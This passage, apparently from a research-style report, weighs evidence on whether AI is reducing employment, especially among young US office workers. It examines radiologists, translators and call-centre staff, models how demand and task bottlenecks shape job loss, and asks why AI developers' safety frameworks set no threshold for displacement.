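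This hardly conflicts with the payroll study, which also finds only modest differences when it pools all ages. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in Stanford's sample in 2022, and about 57% of those jobs were in the two most exposed groups, so young workers in those groups held roughly 4% of all jobs. A 21-point difference in growth for that 4% comes to about 0.9% of total employment over three and a half years. The household survey is also too small to track young people in particular occupations without a lot of noise.

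Between 2022 and 2024, the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in the ADP data. In the American Community Survey, a larger national survey, it was only 2.2 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. The two sources nearly agree in professional, information and financial services, at 23.1 and 21.3 points. They differ in education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows exposed young workers doing much better than unexposed ones. A change in how the Census Bureau weights responses may explain some of the difference, but the survey's national gap is still only 4.7 points without weights. The 19% figure therefore probably overstates what happened to young Americans as a whole, even if it is about right for private-sector office work.

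In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark to official employment records. Their 2026 revision, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, ruled out effects larger than 2% on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's launch. According to the 2025 version, the result also held for heavy users and early-career jobs.

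| Study | Records | Comparison | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US payrolls to June 2026 | More and less exposed occupations, by age | 19% shortfall at ages 22–25; no comparable gap for experienced workers |
| Budget Lab at Yale | US household survey | More and less exposed occupations, all workers | Little relationship |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish official records, two years after ChatGPT | Workers and workplaces, by chatbot use | No effect above 2% on earnings or hours |

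The studies disagree partly because they count different things. Someone who never gets a first job has no earnings or hours to compare, so worker-level figures leave out the people who seem to be losing out in the United States. Workplace-level figures should show some of that loss, unless firms hire experienced staff instead of juniors.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that Humlum and Vestergaard found the same age pattern in Denmark, with young people in exposed jobs falling behind. But the changes at individual firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged AI use. If chatbots were replacing junior staff, firms that encouraged their use should have cut back more. This is the most serious evidence against an AI explanation, but it isn't decisive, because staff also use chatbots without encouragement. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) also reports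 that most employers in exposed occupations now have some chatbot initiative, which leaves few firms untouched by AI for comparison.

By contrast, US studies link AI adoption to falling employment among junior and young workers. In research that Stanford's note summarises, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with firms that didn't. Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't identify individual firms in the ADP data, so they compared states. Employment of the most exposed young workers fell by about 19% in the states with the most Claude use relative to their workforce, and fell least in the states with the least use. However, heavy-use states may also have more technology companies, so the comparison doesn't rule out the after-effects of the industry's hiring boom as a cause.

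### White-collar jobs that never appeared

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. The report found that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued at its 2005–19 pace (as reported in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to people "not being hired in the first place".

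The agreement with the payroll data on hiring lends the estimate some support, since the method is so different. But a trend line can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that slows growth, and a small change in the trend changes the estimate a lot. If white-collar employment would have grown half a percentage point a year more slowly after 2019 even without AI, the shortfall would shrink from 1.5 million to roughly 400,000.

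Weak demand doesn't look like the main cause. The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) noted that finance, information and business services kept increasing their output while cutting jobs, so the labour needed for each unit of output ($h$ in $L = Q \times h$) must have fallen. AI could have caused this, but so could companies hiring too many people in 2021 and later finding they could manage without them.

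The Burning Glass report also found that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–26 average in the year to June 2026. The share hardly changed in the broader economy. This finding fits the payroll pattern better than the 1.5 million figure does, because it compares industries by their use of AI.

New graduates are the most likely to be missing from these jobs. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by five percentage points among graduates of the most AI-exposed majors. It also found that their earnings fell by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. In *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, Palmer (2026) compared the job market for some graduates, mostly in computer science and related fields, to that of a major recession.

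This can be true even though Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base pay in exposed occupations had hardly diverged from pay elsewhere. A computer science graduate who ends up working in a shop earns much less than a programmer, but programmers' average pay doesn't change, so data on pay by occupation don't show the loss.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

A more direct approach is to look at the reasons employers give for cutting jobs. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks these reasons. *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026), a post from the Center for AI Safety, reports that the firm counted more than 100,000 cuts attributed to AI in the first half of 2026. That is about one for every 1,500 American workers.

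The count could easily be too high. A chief executive who over-hired, or whose sales are falling, may prefer to tell investors that AI has made the company more efficient. A company might also cut staff to free up money for AI investment, in which case people lose their jobs without AI doing any of their work. The count also doesn't subtract the people who find new jobs or the jobs that AI creates, and neither does the CAIS dashboard, which converts the cuts into lost wages.

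The count of layoffs attributed to AI could also be far too low. If AI reduces employment mainly by slowing hiring, as the payroll data suggest, a layoff count misses most of the effect. Companies also have reasons not to disclose that they are replacing people with AI. Nobody knows how far off the count is in either direction, so it is a poor trigger for policy.

Employers' forecasts of job cuts are no better supported by evidence. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cited a survey in which a third of organisations expected AI to reduce their workforce over the coming year. Expected cuts exceeded those already made in nearly every business function.

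### What else could explain the hiring slowdown

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether several other factors could explain the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. They added these factors to a statistical comparison of the two groups. Allowing for a factor that explained the gap should shrink it. The figures cover November 2022 to June 2026, for workers aged 22 to 25 at firms with records going back to 2018.

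| Factor allowed for | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 points |
| All three together | −8.0 points |

The near-identical second figure is limited evidence against interest rates as the cause, because the measure of rate sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods. It may not capture how consultancies and software firms responded to the rate rises of 2022. The timing is stronger evidence, since the gap among young workers kept widening as rates stabilised and then fell. Rates may well have started the slowdown, but they are a weak explanation for the past year.

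Pandemic over-hiring seems to explain only part of the fall in young people's employment in exposed occupations. Relative to the least exposed occupations, their employment rose by about 13 points between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall had reversed the earlier rise by late 2022. The other 17 came afterwards, when a simple correction should have been over.

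A hiring correction can overshoot, though. If few experienced people quit and managers don't want to fire them, a firm can stay overstaffed for years, and a hiring freeze affects young workers first. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore checked jobs that don't require a degree and workers aged 18 to 21, because exposed and unexposed workers in these groups depend on new hiring to a more similar degree. They found much the same gap. Hill (2026) concluded in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market* that newer research strengthens the case for AI as a cause of graduates' difficulties, but that the technology industry's hiring correction is still part of the explanation.

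**Taxes on software work.** From 2022, US companies could no longer deduct the full cost of research, including software development, in the year they spent the money. That made programmers more expensive just as hiring slowed. The change may have contributed to the fall in young developers' employment, which Stanford HAI put at nearly 20% since 2024. But excluding computer occupations leaves the gap across all occupations essentially the same, and excluding technology firms makes it only slightly smaller. Young customer service representatives have also lost jobs, which the tax change does not explain.

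**Offshoring and remote work.** Jobs that people can do from home are also the easiest to send abroad, as Blinder argued. But offshoring would not explain why young people's employment grew more slowly in on-site jobs that are fairly exposed to AI, such as bank teller, receptionist and file clerk, than in less exposed on-site jobs. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job adverts, found that remote work could explain the fall in junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce this with payroll data, and the dispute remains open.

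Education weakens the AI explanation more than any of these. Controlling for the share of workers with degrees halves the gap, and with all three factors included, the remaining gap is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. In occupations where most workers have degrees, young people's employment fell almost regardless of AI exposure. Pandemic schooling may have left graduates less prepared. Alternatively, the link with degrees may itself reflect AI's effect, because language models are good at the textbook knowledge that universities teach. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, so the data contain few cases that could distinguish between these explanations. AI could account for anywhere from very little to most of the gap, though very little seems unlikely because the decline is concentrated in automated work.

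### Declines that began before AI could do the work

Exposed occupations had been losing their pandemic advantage since mid-2020, more than two years before ChatGPT came out. Even GPT-4o, released in 2024, matched or beat professionals in only 12% of GDPval comparisons, so employers could hardly have replaced many office workers with its predecessors in 2023.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that when Brynjolfsson and colleagues included their broadest set of controls, the fall in employment in exposed occupations became statistically significant only in 2024, and that factors other than AI probably caused the earlier declines. AI's influence may have begun somewhat before 2024, because a gradual effect takes time to become detectable.

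Employers may also have acted on what they expected AI to do. New graduates often cost more to train than they produce at first, so a manager who expects AI to do junior work in two years has less reason to hire them today. In that case the job disappears before AI can do it, and no test of AI's ability would give a warning. Payroll records look the same whether AI filled a position or a manager cancelled it in anticipation.

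Some employers also didn't need professional quality, as the early fall in demand for freelance writing suggests.

### How much notice the scores gave

If AI caused the part of the decline that became detectable in 2024, the exposure ratings in *GPTs are GPTs*, published in March 2023, gave between ten and 21 months' warning. That would have been enough time for a student to choose different courses, but not for a government to run a two-year retraining programme.

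The warning was also vague, because the ratings didn't indicate that the losses would fall on people under 26. A prediction that total employment would fall in the most exposed fifth of occupations would have been wrong. The ratings were still useful for predicting young people's employment, which rose in about 30% of the occupations in the most exposed fifth and about 60% of those in the least exposed fifth. A prediction of no growth would therefore have been right about 70% of the time in the most exposed fifth and 40% in the least exposed.

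The other measures came too late to give early warning for this group. The Anthropic Economic Index, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index all appeared in 2025, and the gap had reached about 15% by July of that year. Adoption surveys might give longer notice. In Denmark, chatbots had spread widely and changed people's tasks while earnings and hours stayed the same, and Humlum warns in RFBerlin's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* that headline employment and wage figures miss this transformation. The change in tasks counts as early notice only if losses eventually follow.

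Payroll data are available quickly compared with official statistics, with June's figures out in August. Stanford's researchers hope that young workers will be a leading indicator for everyone else, and the dashboard shows faint signs of a similar pattern among workers up to age 34. At firms with records since 2021, employment of 26-to-30-year-olds grew 7.4 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed. At firms with records since 2018, the difference was 4.8 points and could be due to chance.

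That gap could grow even if AI has not started to displace experienced workers. Someone who failed to get a first programming job at 24 in 2023 is 27 now, and is missing from the next age group for the same reason. To tell whether displacement is spreading, researchers would need to track whether employers are hiring fewer experienced workers from outside and whether more of those already in exposed occupations are losing their jobs.

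## Radiologists, translators and call-centre staff: how automated tasks affect jobs

AI took over, or seemed about to take over, a central task in the work of radiologists, translators and call-centre staff. The United States now has more radiologists than ten years ago, but the number of translators has fallen. Call-centre employment is falling worldwide, although the Philippines was still adding jobs in 2025. An exposure score alone would not have predicted these differences, because it leaves out how much more work customers will buy, which tasks still need a person, and whether the law lets a machine do the job alone.

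### Radiologists: a shortage ten years after Hinton's forecast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that the number of active US radiologists has grown by about 10% in ten years. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. In May 2026, about a fifth of the 7,469 advertised jobs had been open for more than 60 days.

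Hinton has since said he was talking only about image analysis, and on that he was partly right. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes a model from 2017 that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But a model's accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points on scans from another hospital, and most models look for a single condition in one type of image.

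Reading images is also only part of a radiologist's job. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that it took up 36% of staff radiologists' time. They spent the rest on work such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. The figure is old, and radiologists who work remotely probably spend far more of their time on images.

### Translators: slower growth, then a fall

Translators had to compete with a free product long before ChatGPT. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after Google released its Translate app in 2010, and found that translator employment did worse where people used the app more. Because there could have been other local causes, they also used an instrumental variable, which isolates differences in app use that should be unrelated to local demand for translators, and the result held.

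At first, machine translation mostly kept new translation jobs from being created. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* reports that Google Translate slowed the profession's growth, and that the number of translators has fallen markedly in the past five years. Their share of US employment is now almost 20% below its peak, and their pay has slipped too. The fall began before ChatGPT's launch, so chatbots can't have caused all of it. If the figure includes interpreters, as O*NET's does, the loss among people who translate text may be larger.

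### Call centres: a global fall and Philippine growth

Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts call-centre headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount was lower than a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters, but in none of the 62 earlier quarters on record. The decline began in rich countries.

Revelio, a workforce data firm, also compared call centres with other office work in middle-income countries. The two grew together until ChatGPT's launch. Since then call centres have stalled or shrunk while other white-collar work has kept growing, so a general slump in office hiring can't be the whole explanation. Of the call-centre workers who change jobs, only 10.8% move into technical support, software or similar roles with higher median pay. Half move to other customer service, sales or office jobs,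 usually for less money.

In the Philippines, by contrast, contact-centre and business-process companies added about 60,000 workers in 2025, a rise of 3.7% to 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The wider outsourcing industry has cut its 2028 employment target from 2.5 million to at most 2.14 million, but the old target would have required growth of 9.6% a year, so it was probably too ambitious with or without AI.

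Both sets of figures can be right. The Philippine total comes from an industry association and includes back-office work as well as phone calls. It stops at the end of 2025, while Revelio's steepest fall came in its most recent quarter. Work may also have moved to the Philippines from richer countries. The economist Emma Harrington, quoted in Fortune (2026), thinks AI makes it easier to trade labour across borders by lowering language barriers. An early AI translation feature on eBay, for example, raised exports by 17.5%. AI translation could therefore help call centres in Manila win contracts, even as it takes work from translators.

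### How much more work customers will buy

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat production as a set of tasks, each done by people or by machines. Automation takes tasks away from workers, but it also lowers costs, so customers may buy more and employers may need more people for the remaining tasks. New tasks can also appear. *Automation* (Restrepo, 2023) reviews the theory and the evidence.

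A short model shows how the first two effects can offset each other. In the formula for total hours of work, $L = Q \times h$, suppose AI cuts the hours per unit, $h$, by a share $s$ and the price falls by the same share. How much more customers buy depends on the elasticity of demand, $e$, which is roughly the percentage rise in purchases when the price falls by 1%. If $e$ is constant, purchases grow by a factor of $(1-s)^{-e}$, so

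$$\frac{L_{\text{new}}}{L_{\text{old}}} = (1-s) \times (1-s)^{-e} = (1-s)^{1-e}$$

The middle column below shows what happens when AI halves the labour per unit.

| Elasticity of demand | Employment if the price falls by 50% | Employment if the price falls by 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% of old level | 56% |
| 1 | 100% | 63% |
| 1.5 | 141% | 70% |

The model assumes that competition passes every saving on to customers, that the AI costs almost nothing, and that quality and hours per worker stay the same. It also assumes that nothing else changes demand and that every unit still needs some human work.

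The assumption about prices matters most. If wages make up 40% of the price, halving the labour lowers the price by only 20%, as in the last column. Employment then falls even at an elasticity of 1.5, and it would take an elasticity of about 3.1 to keep everyone in work. People who cite growing demand as a reason not to worry about automation often don't consider how far prices would fall.

Radiologists went through an earlier jump in productivity when hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. Mousa cites a study of a Vancouver hospital where radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for plain X-rays and by 98% for CT scans. To keep the same number of radiologists busy, the number of images would have had to rise by the same percentages. In the United States, imaging per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, and no radiologists lost their jobs. Insured patients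 rarely see the full price of a scan, but they notice the wait. The median time to report an X-ray for patients sent home from emergency departments fell from 76 hours to 38, and doctors ordered scans they would previously have skipped.

Radiologists are busy today for reasons besides elastic demand. Radiology caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, but the population was also ageing and more people had health insurance. Growth from those two causes would have protected radiologists' jobs even if cheaper scans had attracted no extra patients.

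Demand for translation can grow a lot as the price falls without creating more work for translators, because not every translation needs human work. People now translate far more text than they used to, but someone who pastes a menu into Google Translate doesn't hire a translator.

For call centres, the forecast depends on whether it covers the whole world or one country. Worldwide demand is probably inelastic, because cheaper support doesn't give customers many more problems to call about, but a single country can still gain a lot of work by taking contracts from others. A study cited by The Straits Times found that AI assistance raised the number of issues support staff resolved per hour by 15%, which cuts labour per issue by 13%. With invented elasticities of 0.5 for the world and 1.5 for the Philippines, the model gives a 7% fall in global employment and a 7% rise in Philippine employment.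 These figures are not estimates, but they illustrate how the same technology can reduce employment globally while raising it in one country.

The chief executive of TaskUs, an outsourcing company, has said that AI agents could cut support costs by 25% to 50%, according to Revelio Labs. If labour per issue and prices fell by as much, and the price elasticity of demand were 0.5, global customer-support employment would drop by 13% to 29%.

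### When one weak step spoils the result

The demand model treats an hour saved on one task like an hour saved on any other. In many jobs, though, the tasks depend on each other. Suppose a piece of work has ten steps and AI gets each one right 95% of the time. If errors are independent and any error ruins the result, the whole job succeeds

$$0.95^{10} \approx 60\%$$

of the time. A test of the separate steps would give the AI 95%, but a customer would get unusable work two times in five.

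*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) examines how automating tasks affects workers. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. The model multiplies the quality of every task to get the quality of the product, so better work on one task makes good work on the others more valuable.

Suppose AI does nine of a task's ten steps and a person does the last. An average worker gets that step right 80% of the time, and an expert always does. If the AI's steps are each 80% reliable, all nine succeed only 13% of the time, and hiring the expert instead of the average worker adds less than three percentage points to the overall success rate. At 95% reliability, the expert adds about 13 points, and at 99%, about 18. As the AI improves, an employer has more reason to pay for an expert. That reason disappears once AI can do the tenth step too.

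Workers can also spend the time they save on their remaining tasks. If AI took over all image reading from the radiologists in the 2012 study, they would have 56% more time for everything else. Gans and Goldfarb show that partial automation can raise workers' income for these reasons. They conclude that exposure scores, which add up tasks one by one, overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other in this way. The number of people an employer needs still depends partly on demand.

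In the same model, however, employers may find it worthwhile to automate several linked tasks only as a bundle, so they can switch to automation suddenly even when AI improves smoothly. An occupation might look safe for years, with rising pay, and then lose many jobs once the last difficult step is automated. The average share of exposed tasks would hardly change at that point.

How well the model fits depends on how serious an error is. Missing a tumour can make an otherwise perfect radiology report worthless, but a translated menu with one odd phrase is still useful, and some callers only want to know when a parcel will arrive. Imperfect AI can therefore take over much of the work of translators and call-centre staff while radiologists stay in demand. Acemoglu and Restrepo have warned about "so-so" technologies, which are just good enough to replace workers but don't lower costs enough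 to create much new demand.

### Rules, liability and slow adoption

US radiologists also have legal protection that most translators lack. Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan's interpretation only if a licensed physician does the final read. Regulators demand much stronger evidence for software that works without a doctor. Mousa found that malpractice insurers often refuse to cover such software because one defect could harm many patients.

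Some hospital managers think these rules are now the main obstacle. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said in March 2026 that the hospitals could already replace "a great deal of radiologists" if they took on the regulatory challenge. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, told Radiology Business that AI-only readings would immediately lead to patient deaths. Neither man is neutral, since Katz wants to cut costs and Suhail's profession is under threat.

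The best trials support a position between theirs. European breast-screening programmes usually have two people read every mammogram. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026) describes two trials in which AI reduced human reading by 44% and 46% with equivalent accuracy, while a radiologist remained accountable. If AI reduced all image reading by 44%, radiologists like those in the 2012 study would save about 16% of their working time, and a 19% rise in work would fill the time saved.

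The rules have begun to change. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara received European certification for software that clears normal-looking mammograms without a radiologist seeing them. Vara estimates that about 97% of screening mammograms are normal, so the potential saving is large. But The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that the main study behind the product tested AI working alongside radiologists, and that whether anyone uses it alone will depend on national screening guidelines. Radiologists' good employment record since 2016 is weak evidence of what will happen once such rules are removed.

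Even permitted tools spread slowly. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48% of radiologists used AI at all. One company says its report-writing software saves close to an hour per shift. If all those users saved a tenth of their working time, the profession would save about 5% of its hours, which a year and a half of caseload growth at the recent rate would absorb. That saving would barely show in employment figures if it were spread over ten years, but if it came suddenly, it could cause layoffs before demand had time to respond.

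High adoption doesn't necessarily mean displacement, either. In 2001, Medicare began paying extra for mammograms read with an earlier kind of detection software, and by 2010 doctors used the software on about 74% of mammograms. In one large study, clinics that adopted it performed 20% more biopsies and found no more cancers. A usage index would have shown the software spreading through the field, but Medicare paid for its use only if a radiologist also read the image.

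### What a forecaster could measure beforehand

Legal protection is the easiest of these factors to add to a forecast, because anyone can check whether an occupation's rules require a licensed person to sign the work, whether insurers cover a machine's mistakes, and who pays. Changes to these rules usually leave a public record before they affect jobs, so Vara's certificate is a more specific warning for screening radiologists than another rise in a benchmark score. But legal changes can also affect jobs for reasons unrelated to AI. HCAMag's *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (2026) describes stalled US bills that would discourage companies from moving call-centre work abroad, which might reduce Philippine employment if Congress passed them.

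Researchers could also measure how workers divide their time, which O*NET's task lists don't show. The finding that hospital radiologists spend 36% of their time reading images was available four years before Hinton made his prediction. A forecaster could have seen from it that even perfect image reading by AI would leave most of the job untouched. Time shares don't show which tasks are bottlenecks, but tests of whole projects can help identify them if testers record where a person had to step in.

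Demand is harder to forecast. Past price cuts and waiting times give some idea of its elasticity, as the switch from film did for radiology, but a much larger fall in cost could take demand outside the range of past experience. In the short term, unfilled jobs are a useful sign of unmet demand. The UK has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, according to *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist*, so hospitals there could automate a lot of the work before they had more radiologists than they needed. The forecaster would also need to know how many customers will accept a worse product if it is free. For translation, use of the free app provided early evidence of this.

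Adoption is mostly visible only as it happens, though companies sometimes announce their plans. The call-centre operator TP, for example, aims to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts. Such targets give some notice, but they mix AI with ordinary cost-cutting, and the jobs lost may be at a contractor. HCAMag reports that Commonwealth Bank of Australia scaled back an offshore contract after introducing AI, and that hundreds of people lost their jobs as a result, without a formal layoff process at the bank.

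A forecaster who considered these factors in 2016 could plausibly have expected radiologists to do better than translators. The three occupations are useful examples because their outcomes are known and differ, but it is easy to explain known outcomes in hindsight, and almost any explanation can fit three cases. A fair test would record the legal barriers, time shares, unfilled jobs and likely bottlenecks for a few hundred occupations now, publish a dated forecast for each, and later check whether these forecasts were more accurate than those based on the exposure score alone.

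## Why developers' safety frameworks leave out job loss

Even an excellent forecast of job losses would not oblige an AI developer to do anything. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) all set thresholds for biological weapons and for automated AI research, but none sets one for employment.

| Framework | What has a threshold | Where other harms go |
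|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | The rest of its safety work |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Its usage policy and research on societal impacts |
| Google, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misaligned AI | Its wider responsibility and safety practices |

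A company may consider a risk important and still leave it out of its safety framework. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks either. All three companies study AI's effects on work, through GDPval, the Anthropic Economic Index and Google's ATLAS report, but their frameworks don't connect those measurements to decisions about building or releasing models.

METR compared the policies of twelve developers, none of them Chinese, and found that all of them leave out job loss. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published a framework with red lines for cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control, but not for job loss. China's national AI Safety Governance Framework of 2024 lists changing views of employment among the ways AI could unsettle society, but it sets no threshold, and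 a standards committee wrote it for the whole industry.

OpenAI is now revising its framework. In August 2026, while part of its work on Astra was on hold, it announced that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The additions it described cover monitoring, alignment and security, but not the economy.

### What the companies give as reasons

None of the three frameworks explains why job loss is missing, so the reasons must be inferred from the companies' general statements about scope. Anthropic limits its policy to catastrophic risks, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and wants to keep it focused on the risks it ranks highest. Mass unemployment in many countries at once might count as destabilisation, but the policy does not include it in its list of dangers.

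Anthropic leaves concerns outside its safety framework to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. A usage policy can forbid fraud but can't realistically stop a company from automating its invoices. Job loss is therefore left to the research, including the Economic Index, which gives the public useful information without committing Anthropic to act on it.

OpenAI came closest to explaining this omission in April 2025, when it stopped testing how well its models could change people's minds. Persuasion, like job loss, is a diffuse harm, meaning one that builds up from many ordinary uses with no single event or culprit. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that recent models had already reached "medium" risk on persuasion when the testing stopped. OpenAI explained that persuasion didn't fit its criteria for severe harm, and that many of the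 problems "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". It could give almost the same explanation for leaving out job loss.

A critic on the forum LessWrong thought OpenAI was mistaken to leave persuasion out. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the critic inferred that OpenAI had done so because it saw the problem as "mundane and reversible", and doubted it would stay that way.

Google kept a version of the category that OpenAI removed. Its threshold for harmful manipulation, which it calls exploratory, covers a model that can substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a likely result. Google argues that very costly security measures are not justified because this harm would develop more slowly than others and society could defend itself.

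OpenAI has since brought manipulation back in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its legal obligations and which also covers cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The company still thinks monitoring after release may suit manipulation better than testing before it. Both documents show that a framework can include a diffuse harm without promising to halt development over it.

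### Plausible and measurable

A risk has to meet five criteria to become one of OpenAI's tracked categories. OpenAI says Meta's Frontier AI Framework informed these criteria. Under the February 2025 version of Meta's framework, an outcome had to be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI changed "catastrophic" to "severe" and added that the capability behind the risk must be measurable.

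A risk is plausible if someone can identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm. Job loss meets this criterion. AI does a task for less than a worker costs, employers hire fewer people, and the people they don't hire earn less elsewhere or nothing at all. This has probably happened already to some freelance writers and to some young people in occupations exposed to AI. The number of radiologists has grown and payroll records show no mass displacement, but a risk can be plausible before the severe harm happens. OpenAI tracks biological weapons, for example, although no terrorist has yet killed thousands of people with AI's help.

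Job loss has a harder time meeting the measurability criterion. OpenAI wants tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". The best GDPval score rose from 48% to 85% in seven months, with no comparable change in employment. High exposure scores also didn't distinguish occupations that would grow from those that would shrink.

Tests of biological weapons risk have a similar weakness, but it is less obvious because there have been too few attacks to show how well the results predict one. OpenAI, for example, tests whether a model can help with five stages of making such a weapon, from the idea to its release. Researchers can compare tests of office work with payrolls, which is partly why they have found a poor match.

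AI ability leads to harm more directly with weapons than with jobs, though. One capable group can carry out an attack, while large-scale job loss takes separate decisions by many thousands of employers, who must also consider costs, the law and their customers. A test of ability alone would therefore probably fail this criterion.

A threshold that combined ability with use might work better, and Anthropic has set a precedent. Its list of thresholds is headed "Capability or usage threshold", and its sabotage threshold applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. The same model could therefore meet that threshold at one company but not another. A displacement threshold could likewise depend partly on how many employers had handed a kind of work over to AI.

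### How many lost jobs would count as severe

OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes "hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage". The framework doesn't give a time period, but published estimates of what people lose when they are laid off give a rough idea of how many layoffs would cause that much damage.

In 2011 the economists Steven Davis and Till von Wachter estimated the earnings that American men lost in the 20 years after a mass layoff. Valued at the time of the layoff, the loss came to 1.4 years of previous pay if national unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. If the total damage is $D$, each worker loses $k$ years of pay, and annual pay is $w$, the number of displaced workers is

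$$N = \frac{D}{k \times w}$$

The smallest sum that could count as "hundreds of billions" is $200 billion. If displaced workers earned $60,000 a year and each lost 1.4 years' pay, or $84,000, it would take 2.4 million of them to reach that threshold, and if each lost 2.8 years' pay, it would take 1.2 million. Either number is roughly 1% of American workers, far fewer than most people probably imagine when they hear of an AI jobs catastrophe.

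The men in that study had been with their employers for at least three years. A graduate who never gets a first job in her field loses less. Suppose her starting salary is 13% below $60,000, in line with the Census Bureau paper's finding for the most exposed majors. Suppose also that the gap closes steadily over ten years, as it roughly does for people who graduate into a recession. She would lose about $39,000 in total, and about five million graduates like her would together lose $200 billion.

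These figures put the losses described so far in proportion:

| Group | People | Assumed loss each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every US interpreter and translator | 75,300 | $84,000 | $6 billion |
| US layoffs that employers blamed on AI, first half of 2026 | 100,000 | $84,000 | $8 billion |
| Shortfall in US white-collar jobs, if AI caused all of it and it fell on new graduates | 1.5 million | $39,000 | $59 billion |
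| Established workers needed to reach the threshold | 2.4 million | $84,000 | $200 billion |

Even on generous assumptions, AI has not yet caused losses in the United States that OpenAI would call severe. But on the most generous of those assumptions, losses would have to grow only three or four times to reach that level, which is not a large gap given how fast the models are improving.

A more basic objection is that lost wages may not be damage to the economy at all. Suppose an employer pays a bookkeeper $60,000 a year and replaces her with AI that costs $5,000 a year. If she spends the next year looking for work, she loses $60,000 and the employer, or its customers, gain $55,000, so the country is only $5,000 worse off. If she then finds a job that pays $45,000, and her work there is worth that much, she is $15,000 a year poorer than before while everyone else is $55,000 richer. National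 income is then $40,000 a year higher than before she was replaced.

A loss can be damage even when somebody else gains from it. If hackers emptied a million bank accounts, the money would still exist, but people would still count the theft as damage. Automation, unlike theft, is legal, and courts don't usually make a firm compensate workers or rivals who lose out because it found a cheaper way to operate. The gains to others are a good reason for a legal system to permit automation, but they don't reduce the harm to a bookkeeper who loses her job.

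Some of the harm is death, which isn't a transfer on any view. Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter found that death rates among long-serving men in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs in the 1970s and 1980s were 50% to 100% higher than expected in the following year. If about three in 1,000 displaced workers would have died that year anyway, a 50% increase would mean 1.5 extra deaths per 1,000, or 3,600 among 2.4 million displaced workers. That would meet the other part of OpenAI's definition, death or grave injury to thousands of people. The estimate is probably too high for people in their twenties, whose death rates are low, and for countries where losing a job doesn't mean losing health insurance. Still, the case for calling mass displacement severe doesn't depend on how one accounts for wages.

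### Whether mass job loss would be new

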